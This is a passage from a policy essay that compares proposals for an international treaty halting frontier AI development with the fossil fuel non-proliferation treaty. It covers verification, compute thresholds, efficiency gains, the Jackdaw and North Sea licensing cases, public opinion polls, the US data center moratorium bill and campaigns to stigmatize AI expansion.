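Verification would begin with an inventory. Within 120 days, each party would have to register every cluster of AI chips above a modest size and place it in a declared facility, then update the register at least every 90 days. Newell similarly proposed a public registry of existing and planned fossil fuel extraction sites. Inspectors would check how operators used the chips by measuring power and network traffic, or by rerunning some of the declared work. If inspectors could not determine how the chips were being used, the operator would have to switch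 them off. Research is harder to inspect because it may leave no large object to find. The draft relies on whistleblowers, interviews and tracking where researchers work, and Scher called this one of the plan's weak points.

The nuclear treaty shows why exit rules matter. It lets a party leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Under the MIRI draft, a state that left would be treated like any other non-party, and members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them. Even sales of those machines between members would need the Council's unanimous approval, which would depend partly on how likely the buyer was to withdraw. The Council could also cap chip production, so that no member could stockpile chips, leave and quickly train a forbidden model.

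These measures would restrain most countries, but they would do much less to restrain the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips, or China, which has its own growing chip industry. If either left the agreement, the other would have to rely on sanctions or, as the draft permits, more forceful ways of disrupting the work.

### A permanent ban or a conditional pause?

The fossil fuel treaty has no provision for resuming expansion once some problem is solved. Participants in the initiative's consultations classed carbon capture, which might make continued burning less harmful, among the "false solutions." Advocates of an AI halt, by contrast, mostly hope for a technical solution. MIRI's draft suggests that restrictions could end after researchers had built a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend.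 Ending restrictions would also require agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring.

Both AI proposals are conditional, but their defaults are opposite. MIRI's draft keeps development halted until the Council agrees to resume it, and any single member can block that decision. The Observatory's treaty allows development to continue until the safety institutes find the risk unacceptable.

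The Observatory's version is easier to sign, because a government that thinks the danger is remote gives up little at first. Its main weakness is that it waits for the institutes to detect the danger, and their tests may miss it. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where nobody can see the edge but everyone knows it is getting closer. Many of the institutes also belong to governments that would lose money and influence by ordering a pause. The Existential Risk Observatory's example of a numerical risk limit is the American nuclear regulator's goal of less than one chance in 10,000 a year of damage to a reactor's core. Engineers can estimate that figure from known components and decades of operation, but nobody can yet make a similar estimate for a model that developers have not trained.

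MIRI's version handles uncertainty better, but a Council member that was behind in AI, or that benefited from the halt, could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to lift it. One compromise is a fixed term like that of the nuclear treaty, which originally ran for 25 years before its parties met and extended it indefinitely. If an AI halt had a much shorter term, governments would have to defend it regularly, but they would also be tempted to prepare for the halt's end as each deadline approached.

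### Can benefits buy consent?

Shared access could be a good offer for most countries. They were not going to build frontier models anyway, and under MIRI's draft they could buy chips only if they joined. The nuclear treaty similarly offered civilian technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

An oil exporter loses revenue, which other countries can at least try to replace. The United States and China each fear losing an advantage over the other, and a transition fund cannot give both of them a lead. The amount of money involved is also a problem. Scher put the market for ozone-depleting chemicals at the time of the Montreal Protocol at around $10 billion, and compared it with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. A market's size and a company's share value are different measures, but Nvidia's sales alone were about $130 billion in the fiscal year before the talk.

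Scher replies that the advantage is an illusion, because a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its owner along with everyone else, while a nuclear arsenal strengthens the country that owns it. A government that believed this would need no payment. But the argument is strongest for the last step towards superintelligence and weakest for the next step, which is the one a treaty has to stop. A somewhat better model might help an army or an intelligence agency without endangering its owner.

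Rivals have given up military advantages before, usually in exchange for military concessions. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which MIRI cites as a precedent for scrapping existing weapons, Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than Britain or the United States, partly because both agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. MIRI's draft contains the beginnings of a similar trade, although MIRI does not present it that way. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, so China could buy hardware that American export controls now restrict, while the United States would gain inspectors in Chinese data centers. The naval bargain lasted little more than a decade. Japan decided that the smaller fleet was no longer acceptable and gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving.

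## Drawing the line between new frontier development and existing AI use

A treaty that ends expansion but leaves existing use alone has to define "new". A government could call an oil field new at several points in its development, sometimes decades apart. A company usually needs an exploration licence and then a production licence, though some countries combine the two. Later it makes a final investment decision, which commits the money to build, and a regulator consents to the development plan. Once the field is running, the company may connect a nearby deposit to the same platform by pipeline, which the industry calls a tieback. People can reasonably disagree about whether a tieback is a new field or part of the old one.

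The fossil fuel treaty initiative would act at two of these points. Its proposal for the UN climate talks, published as the UNFCCC's *Plan to coordinate efforts to end expansion of fossil fuels*, would stop both exploration licences and development consents for new projects. According to the plan, new licences may be easier to regulate than existing extraction because fewer people already hold rights. For the same reason, a government tempted to do the minimum will stop issuing licences but keep granting development consents.

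### What Britain's licensing ban stops

The UK government's *North Sea Future Plan* (2025) ends new licences to explore new fields. Existing licences continue, and the regulator can still extend them or let companies transfer them. Wood Mackenzie's *UK government ends oil and gas licensing* points out that their holders can still explore. For known deposits next to licensed areas, the government plans a permit called a Transitional Energy Certificate. The holder may not explore, the deposit must be part of an existing field or linked to one, and the regulator must judge that the work is necessary for an orderly transition. Denmark's equivalent exception is looser and allows exploration, according to Platform's *How We Won, How We Build On It*. A bill to put the British ban into law had its first reading on 4 November 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026).

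The table shows how much oil and gas each definition of "new" would cover. Most of the figures come from the North Sea Transition Authority's *UK Oil and Gas Reserves and Resources* (2025). The split between licensed and unlicensed prospects comes from *Fossil Fuels*, a written answer to Parliament by the energy minister Lord Whitehead (2026).

| What the government refuses | What this adds to the ban | Billion barrels of oil equivalent | Running total |
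|---|---|---|---|
| Licences to explore | Unlicensed prospects that nobody has drilled | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| All new licences, without exceptions | Unlicensed discoveries | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| Development consents | Licensed prospects, licensed discoveries and proposed developments | 4.4 | 9.5 |
| New investment in producing fields | Extra output from fields already running | 1.4 | 10.9 |

British policy falls between the first two rows, because certificates could release some of the unlicensed discoveries. Refusing development consents would stop nearly twice as much as refusing all new licences, and would take effect much sooner. The North Sea Transition Authority's *NSTA Overview 2026* (2026) lists 14 projects moving towards a consent decision, with a total of 800 million barrels. Production typically takes up to ten years to begin after a new licence is granted, and the UK government expected new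 exploration licences to make only a marginal difference to future output.

The Jackdaw gas field shows how much depends on the definition of "new". Its original licence dates from 1970, according to edie's *Jackdaw oil field*, and Shell committed to building it in 2022. In October 2026 the Energy Secretary agreed that the regulator could let production begin. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero said in *Jackdaw gas field gets green light* (2026) that this was consistent with the ban because the field already had a licence. Most people would call Jackdaw's output new gas, and at its peak it should raise British gas production by about 6%.

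AI could have cases like Jackdaw, such as a half-trained model or a data center that a government approved before the treaty. The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as further training, which has its own low limit. A developer therefore could not finish a large run on the grounds that it began before the agreement. The data center could stay open under inspection.

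### Four ways to define new AI

The most common proposal is to draw the line by training compute. A developer has to plan compute in advance, so a regulator can refuse a training run before it starts. But compute is only a rough guide to what the finished model will be able to do.

Limiting the size of computing clusters restricts how fast anyone can train a model. MIRI's draft would require monitoring for every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025. An earlier version that Scher presented set the line at eight. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about a thousand years to match the training of Grok 4, the largest known run, so a secret project with so few chips would be pointless.

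Cluster size cannot separate development from use, because large clusters also serve the public. Scher describes restricting communication between groups of chips as one way to tell them apart. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large updates at every step, but chips that answer users' questions need little contact with other groups. The method would work less well if developers got better at training across distant sites. It is also harder to apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from the results, because much of the computing goes into generating attempts, which looks like ordinary use.

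Capability tests measure the abilities people worry about. MIRI would prefer a limit based on capabilities, but a model must exist before it can be tested, so a test can prevent only its release or the next stage of training. The draft therefore uses tests as a second check, and inspectors could pause an approved training run if the model showed these abilities.

Negotiators could also ban specific activities, such as using AI to automate AI research. This would address the danger that AI systems, however much compute they use, speed up the development of their successors. But the same coding assistant can fix a hospital's booking system or the code that trains a new AI model, and AI developers already use their models to write much of their own code. Inspectors would have to determine the user's purpose, which is hard to observe. Under MIRI's whitelist, training runs above a certain size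 could use only approved techniques. This is easier to check because inspectors could compare the code with the list.

Compute seems the best main criterion, because it is the only one of the four that an inspector can apply to a particular training run before the model exists. The other three are more useful as backups.

### Thresholds in law and in treaty drafts

Governments have already written compute thresholds into law, though only to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier models and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶.

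| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Consequence | What it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Developer must assess and reduce serious risks | Grok 4; DeepSeek-V4 falls just below, before counting later refinement |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Grok 4, but not DeepSeek-V4 |
| MIRI draft, new models | 10²⁴ | Prohibited | Any new run the size of either |
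| MIRI draft, further training of older models | 10²³ | Prohibited | Large upgrades to existing models |
| MIRI draft, monitored training | 10²² | Needs approval in advance | About a week's work for 16 H100s at full speed |

Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold by mid-2025. Fewer exceed the American threshold, but nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many because most leading developers no longer publish their training compute.

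Thresholds vary far more among treaty proposals than among the laws. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which give a numerical threshold. Those four ban training outright above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Under the highest limit, a developer could legally train a model with nearly twice the compute used for Grok 4. The two proposals with the highest training limits also cap the computing speed of a cluster, one at the equivalent of roughly 10,000 H100s and the other at 100,000.

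MIRI chose a low compute threshold because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods could reduce the amount needed. The threshold was slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models from 2025. Copying the EU's or California's threshold into a treaty would be a mistake, since legislators chose those to identify which companies should file paperwork.

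### How soon a fixed limit loosens

Suppose a capability takes C FLOP to reach today, the treaty's limit is L, and better methods divide the compute needed by g each year. The capability fits under the limit after

t = ln(C / L) / ln(g)

years. The threefold yearly fall cited in MIRI's draft, a 2024 estimate, makes g equal to 3. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times the draft's limit of 10²⁴. At a threefold gain each year, the requirement falls to about 2 × 10²⁴ after five years and drops below the limit after 5.7.

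The answer depends heavily on g:

| Starting compute and limit | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, limit of 10²⁴ | 15.3 years | 5.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Grok 4, limit of 10²⁵ | 9.6 years | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |
| DeepSeek-V4, limit of 10²⁴ | 5.6 years | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |

Methods may be cutting the compute needed by more than threefold a year. DeepSeek-V4 was only months behind the leaders on reasoning in 2026, so it should reason at least as well as Grok 4, from July 2025, despite using about a fiftieth of the compute. At a threefold yearly gain, that saving should have taken more than three and a half years. Either methods are improving faster than the estimate, or DeepSeek saved compute by learning from other companies' models, or both. Progress is also uneven. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut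 the compute needed about sevenfold.

Restrictions on research are meant to lower g. If they brought it down to 1.5, Grok 4's abilities would stay out of reach for 15 years under the 10²⁴ limit. That limit could also be lowered. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both accepted it. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall too, because at a threefold gain each year, one chip could do the work of 16 after two and a half years. Eventually inspectors would have to worry about home computers. MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor those and thinks it would be wrong to try.

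A cap on oil production doesn't have this problem, because a barrel of oil contains about as much carbon as it did in 1970.

### Getting more out of existing models

A developer can also make AI more capable without a new large training run, for example by using more computing power each time a model answers a question. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of the puzzles in the ARC-AGI test, and 88% when it had about 172 times as much compute. The model's parameters were the same both times, so a training limit would not have applied. MIRI's draft also exempts techniques such as better prompting from its research restrictions, because they don't change the parameters. Companies could therefore keep building better tools around old models, and some would make the models considerably more capable.

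Further training is harder to separate from routine maintenance. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 chip-hours to turn its V3 model into R1, which reasons through problems at length. If the chips ran at a third of their top speed, that comes to about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly above MIRI's limit for existing models. A more efficient developer could probably make the same improvement within the limit. Several developers could also take turns improving an openly available model, each staying under the limit. California's law partly addresses this by adding a developer's later training to the compute of the original run. A treaty would also need to add up the compute used by different developers.

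Distillation also weakens compute limits. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger, stronger one, so the small model benefits from computing that isn't counted in its own total. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help, to teach several smaller models to reason. Retraining even a 32-billion-parameter model probably took less than 10²² FLOP, which the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. The bill New York's legislators passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the copy cost more than $5 million, but the DeepSeek example would have cost far less.

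Distillation matters less for a halt than the other two methods do, because it mostly spreads existing abilities, and a copy rarely surpasses the original by much. It would be a much bigger problem for a treaty meant to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals.

### Oil fields run down, but models last

Stopping new oil fields eventually reduces production, even if existing ones stay open. British output fell 72% between 1999 and 2023, according to the UK government's *Building the North Sea's Energy Future*. The North Sea Transition Authority put remaining reserves in approved projects at 2.9 billion barrels at the end of 2024, about seven years' production at that year's rate. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Production outpaces resource growth on the NCS* (2026) warns that Norway's output may fall steeply after 2030 without significant discoveries. A country that stops opening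 fields therefore has a limited time to find other energy sources or start importing more.

A trained model does not degrade with use, so someone who uses one to translate letters or check code could keep doing so for decades. A treaty would have to allow worn-out chips to be replaced, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody stockpiled the replacements for a sudden burst of training later. AI campaigners can honestly promise that users would keep the services they already have, although the public may not believe them. Fossil fuel campaigners can only promise that something else will replace the oil.

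The same permanence is a disadvantage if an existing model turns out to be dangerous. An oil field that a treaty doesn't cover will eventually run dry, but a model left out can become more dangerous as people find better ways to use it.

### When the new model is the product

Developers often put a new frontier model straight into the chatbot or coding assistant that people already use, so the frontier model and the everyday product become the same thing. Users can then tell when they get a new model, whereas drivers can't tell whether their gasoline came from a new field or an old one. Under a halt, the product would still work, but subscribers would stop getting the improvements they had come to expect. Companies would lose one of their main ways to attract customers and would fight the treaty for that reason, even if no existing service had to close.

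Some updates would have to continue, because developers retrain models to correct errors, add languages and fix security weaknesses. MIRI's draft lets the technical body make exceptions for activities it considers safe, including medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, and some of these could exceed the main training limit under supervision. General-purpose products could follow a stricter approach based on the British certificates. A developer could retrain an existing model to fix a stated problem, using approved techniques and a small amount of compute, if tests before and after found no increase in any of the dangerous abilities on a list.

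Such a rule would work fairly well for a new language or a security fix, but badly for programming, one of the main things customers pay for. An update that makes a model better at writing a company's software probably also makes it better at AI research, so inspectors would have to refuse it.

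## Stigmatizing expansion without stigmatizing use

A treaty limiting frontier AI would deny people useful products, such as better coding assistants, so it would need public support as well as inspectors. Governments could sustain the treaty more easily if training more powerful models carried a stigma, as testing nuclear weapons does now. Stigma here means shared disapproval that makes it damaging to be associated with an activity, even where the activity is legal. Climate campaigners have tried for more than a decade to attach this stigma to new coal mines and oil fields.

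### How a norm spreads

Slavery and wars of conquest were respectable for much of human history. In an essay for the think tank IPPR, *Anti-fossil fuel norms: a new frontier in climate change politics*, the climate policy scholar Fergus Green argued that climate campaigners could learn from how such practices became repugnant. His 2018 academic article, also called *Anti-fossil fuel norms*, identified divestment, moratoria on new coal mines and bans on fracking as early signs of a similar change.

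In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described three stages in the life of an international norm, a shared standard of acceptable behavior. Activists first persuade a few governments. Once roughly a third of the world's states have accepted the norm, others follow, largely because they don't want to look bad. Eventually people take it for granted and stop arguing about it. The fossil fuel treaty bloc has 30 of the world's nearly 200 states, about half the number needed for the second stage. But Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that a norm also needs the support of the states without which it cannot achieve its purpose, and none of the largest fossil fuel producers has joined.

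Bans appeal to governments differently from carbon taxes. *The logic of fossil fuel bans* (Green, 2018) attributes the appeal of bans to a "logic of appropriateness", in which a government asks what a decent country does as well as what a policy would cost. The visibility of mining makes a ban easier for inspectors to check and helps the public notice when a government breaks it.

Governments can accept a norm without obeying it. In 2009 the G20 countries promised to phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies, an idea that already suited finance ministries and free-market economists. In 2022, when energy prices soared after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, governments spent more than $1 trillion holding down consumer fossil fuel prices.

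Governments can ban expansion for reasons that have little to do with a norm against it. China and the United States both stopped approving new coal mines for a time in the mid-2010s. *Toward a global coal mining moratorium?* (2018) found that they were mostly not following a new norm of keeping coal in the ground. China wanted to protect its mining companies from overcapacity and low prices, and the American debate was largely about whether taxpayers were getting a fair price for public coal. The American pause lasted 14 months, until a new administration lifted it.

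### What divestment changed

The divestment campaign asks universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Someone else buys the shares, so a sale doesn't take money away from the company. According to *Taking away a “social licence”* (Blondeel, 2019), the campaign's ultimate aim is to remove the industry's "social licence to operate", the public acceptance that lets it do business. By 2023 about 1,600 institutions with $40 trillion in total assets had made some commitment to divest. Campaigners often cite the $40 trillion, but fossil fuel shares were only a small part of it.

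The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen concluded in 2021 that divestment raises companies' cost of capital, the return they must offer investors, by too little to change what they build. They calculated that investors holding more than 80% of the world's investable wealth would have to divest to raise that cost by even 1%.

Withholding new money seems to work better than selling old shares. In a 2021 study of 33 countries between 2000 and 2015, Theodor Cojoianu and colleagues found that oil and gas companies raised less capital where more institutions had pledged to divest. However, banks in countries with many pledges and strict environmental policies provided more money to oil and gas companies abroad. Daniel Green and Boris Vallée studied banks with policies against lending to coal companies. Coal companies that depended on those banks cut their borrowing by about a quarter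 compared with others, and were more likely to close plants. Their study is the best evidence that disapproval can reduce production, although coal was an easy target because it was already losing customers to gas and renewable energy.

Divestment also changed the public debate. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman used software to analyze more than 42,000 news articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015. After Bill McKibben and the campaign group 350.org began promoting divestment, ideas that had been marginal in the United States, such as a carbon tax, received more attention and looked more moderate. Divestment itself gained less ground. An AI campaign that demanded a complete halt might make compulsory safety testing look like a reasonable compromise, which would help supporters of testing more than supporters of a halt.

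Norms against fossil fuels have since reached the UN climate talks. *COP26 and the dynamics of anti-fossil fuel norms* (van Asselt and Green, 2023) describes the 2021 Glasgow conference as an important change, because fossil fuels featured prominently in negotiations that had largely avoided them. But production has kept rising. The world burned a record 8.8 billion tonnes of coal in 2024, and American crude oil output also reached a record. The 65 largest banks provided $869 billion to fossil fuel companies that year, $162 billion more than the year before. In 2025 BP raised its planned spending on oil and gas, and the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members had promised to align their lending with climate goals, shut down.

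### Can a treaty shame countries that stay out?

The fossil fuel treaty initiative argues that a treaty would stigmatize continued expansion even in countries that never joined. Peter Newell was more hopeful at a symposium in Bonn in June 2025, according to changemakr.asia. He expects that even big oil and gas producers might want to join as the climate worsens or the initiative gains members.

Weapons treaties provide some evidence for the initiative's claim. The United States never joined the 2008 convention banning cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, but the last American manufacturer, Textron, stopped making them in 2016 because political opposition had made it hard to get foreign sales approved. The Dutch pension fund ABP decided in 2018 to sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons, soon after the UN adopted a treaty banning those weapons, which the Netherlands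 has not joined. But stigma weakens when a government badly wants the weapon. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the convention in 2025.

Textron could sell only to a few governments, whereas an oil company sells into a world market with billions of users, most of whom don't know or care which field their fuel came from. A treaty would probably make some European banks and insurers more reluctant to back new fields, but there is little reason to think it would embarrass a national oil company whose government wants the revenue.

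### What Americans dislike about AI

Most Americans already disapprove of how fast AI is developing. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling center, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. In February, 63% had said AI was advancing too quickly, according to *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026). Between the two surveys, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the risk of human extinction, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). These events seem to have increased discussion of AI's pace more than they changed opinions about it, though the two figures are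 not strictly comparable because Pew offered a "not sure" option.

Concern about advanced AI is widespread too. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

The same people are unhappy with the AI they already have. In an earlier Quinnipiac poll, covered in The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026), 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% a year earlier. More people also expected harm than good in the September poll. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans worried much more about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humans. Someone with that worry might reasonably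 want rules on use and have no strong opinion about the size of training runs.

Disliking AI doesn't stop people from using it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) divides 1,330 Americans by how much they used AI in early 2026 and gives the effect they expected it to have on the country:

| Group | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 11% | 46% |
| Light users | 15% | 47% |
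| Heavy users | 23% | 34% |

Fewer than 200 of them were non-users. Even heavy users were more likely to expect harm than benefit, so a campaign against frontier scaling would not have to rely on people who avoid AI. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders (2026) for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, uses AI to create assignments and is frustrated that the government will not regulate it. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which is compatible with keeping today's services.

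Stigma has to affect how people treat each other, so critical poll answers alone don't amount to it. The clearest evidence of such an effect concerns AI users. In four experiments with more than 4,400 participants, published in 2025, Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found that people expected colleagues to judge them as lazier and less competent for using AI at work, and that observers did judge AI users that way. People who train frontier models don't seem to face comparable stigma outside a fairly small circle.

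A partisan divide could also limit the norm. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this worry in 2023. The share has since risen to 61% among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. American climate politics divided in a similar way, and many Republicans are now proud to support drilling. Opinion on AI has not divided that far, since 54% of Republicans in the AP-NORC survey still said AI was developing too quickly.

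### The data center moratorium

The largest American campaign against AI expansion targets the construction of data centers. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop building AI data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public. More than 100 communities had already imposed their own moratoria, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

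The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton in its findings on the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and its sponsors want to slow AI development. But the bill covers any site used for the "development or operation" of AI models at scale, including data centers that only answer users' questions. It also covers other sites that draw more than 20 megawatts if they have liquid cooling or server racks that use a lot of power.

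Existing data centers could keep running under the bill, much as old oil fields stay open under a ban on new ones. But the bill doesn't limit training, so a developer could devote all its existing chips to the largest training run in history and leave its customers with slower service. The bill also bans upgrades to existing data centers without defining an upgrade. If replacing worn-out chips with newer ones counted, everyday services would gradually deteriorate.

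The conditions for lifting the moratorium are just as broad. Congress would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth. New data centers could not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and they would have to create union jobs. Proof that a frontier model was safe would therefore not be enough to end the moratorium. The bill also bans exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws, probably nearly all countries at first.

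The bill would therefore limit the growth of AI as a whole, and not frontier scaling in particular.

Supporters of a data center moratorium back it for various reasons. At a press conference in November, covered in Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026), Representative Chellie Pingree talked about energy prices, pollution and the electricity grid. In its petition *Congress: Sponsor the AI Data Center Moratorium Act!*, the event's host, the environmental group Food & Water Watch, blames "the use of unregulated AI" as well as data centers for high bills and water shortages. These varied reasons help recruit supporters. Cohen (2026), in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*, argues that opposition to data centers can unite rural and urban voters and Republican and Democratic areas.

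It also makes the coalition fragile, as with the coal moratoria, because developers could satisfy many local opponents by paying for their own power plants and using less water. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called the bill unlikely to advance. The Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, but President Trump, who wants more data centers, could veto the bill.

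The industry has responded by defending everyday use. The Data Center Coalition said a moratorium would "limit internet capacity" and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The objection is fair against this bill but would be much weaker against a limit on training alone.

### A statement against one company

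On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." When they announced the statement, the organizers also accused Anthropic of dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally and of lobbying to weaken safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

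The signers include Bill McKibben and Phil Aroneanu, who co-founded 350.org, so veterans of the divestment movement are now trying to stigmatize an AI company. Other signers include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that distributes openly available models. People with such different views can agree that Anthropic is hypocritical or too powerful, but they presumably don't agree that everyone should stop training larger models.

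Anthropic had apparently not replied to the statement by early December. It has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow development if other countries slowed down too. In the commentary *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, written before the statement, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with bold stands that required substantial sacrifice and with a relatively strong safety culture, but considers that culture inadequate.

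Investors were not deterred. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, a record for a first share sale, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. One day was too short for a fair test, but the fossil fuel case suggests that more time might not have helped. Saudi Aramco set the previous decade's record for a first share sale in 2019, seven years after 350.org took up divestment.

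Singling out Anthropic could also discourage companies from warning about their own technology, since a developer that never did so could not be accused of hypocrisy, however large its training runs. Early divestment campaigners avoided this problem by targeting the 200 companies with the largest reserves of coal, oil and gas, whatever their advertising claimed. An AI campaign could rank developers by training compute, using estimates where companies keep the figure secret.

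### Can disapproval stay on the frontier?

Someone who drives to work can oppose a new oil field without feeling like a hypocrite, because another company drills the well. With AI, the company that trains the next model also runs the chatbot, and users' subscriptions help pay for the training. The fossil fuel campaign has not kept disapproval entirely on producers either. BP popularized the personal carbon footprint in the 2000s, which drew attention to its customers' choices. In 2019, when many Swedes were talking about "flight shame", Sweden's main airports had 4% fewer passengers than the year before.

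Gene editing offers the best reason to think that a norm could separate frontier AI from everyday AI. Thousands of laboratories use the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in 2023. But when the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of embryos that became babies, other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Scientists who use CRISPR every day uphold this taboo, even though editing embryos might prevent inherited diseases. They give up little by doing so, because most couples at risk can have their embryos screened instead.

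Campaigners have also opposed one part of a company's business without objecting to the rest. In 1986 an American group called INFACT began a boycott of General Electric's light bulbs and appliances because the company made parts for nuclear weapons. General Electric left the weapons business in the early 1990s, probably more because of shrinking military budgets than the boycott, and INFACT ended its campaign. The company could give up weapons without making its refrigerators any worse, but an AI developer that stopped training new models while its rivals continued would soon be selling an outdated product. A treaty would help by requiring those rivals to stop too.

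The argument against separating expansion from use is that the next model might bring large benefits. AI companies promise faster economic growth and cures for diseases. These promises are hard to counter because the cures have no substitutes and nobody can disprove the promises without building the model. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows that many people who worry about AI also find them believable. A campaigner who calls the next training run shameful is therefore asking sick people to give up a possible cure to avoid a danger that is also unproven.

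That seems a bigger obstacle than one company doing both jobs. It would shrink if existing models could do much of the promised medical research, or if an accident made the danger easier to see. Otherwise, campaigners may find it easier to make "not until it is safe" a respectable position than to make training shameful.

An observer could look for these signs:

| What to watch | Disapproval of frontier scaling | Disapproval of all AI |
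|---|---|---|
| Laws that campaigners ask for | Limits on large training runs | Bans on data centers or AI products |
| Heavy users' opinions | They support a halt about as much as other people do | Support for a halt comes mainly from people who avoid AI |
| Jobs | Engineers refuse to train larger models but still build AI tools | People hide that they use AI at work |
| Finance | Lenders refuse to fund larger training runs but fund other AI services | Lenders avoid AI companies altogether |
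| Advertising | Companies stop boasting that a new model is more powerful | Companies stop mentioning that a product uses AI |

In late 2026 the evidence points mostly to disapproval of all AI. The moratorium bill has more support in Congress than any proposal to ban large training runs, and in the workplace experiments people were penalized for using AI. Coxon's resignation is a sign of a narrower norm against expansion alone, but developers still advertise each new model as their most powerful yet.

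## Finding who controls the supply: state-owned oil and privately held AI inputs

Only someone with legal power over the site can stop a new oil field, however strongly other people disapprove of it. In most countries that is the government, because it owns the oil. Britain's Parliament gave the Crown ownership of underground petroleum in 1934, so companies there have no right to drill until the government grants a licence. Ministers could stop issuing new exploration licences without taking away anything a company already had.

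Unlike state-owned oil, the inputs to frontier AI are mostly privately held. Companies design the chips, run most of the data centers and keep the trained models. In most countries they don't need government permission to begin a training run.

### The right to leave oil in the ground

In the 1950s and 1960s, newly independent countries wanted control over the foreign companies that extracted their oil and minerals. The UN General Assembly's *Permanent sovereignty over natural resources* (1962), or resolution 1803, recognized their right to set rules for the "authorization, restriction or prohibition" of extraction. It passed by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*. Its supporters mostly wanted a larger share of the profits, but the word "prohibition" also covers a ban on drilling. Two other clauses make bans more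 expensive by requiring governments to pay "appropriate compensation" for property they expropriate and to honor investment agreements they freely signed.

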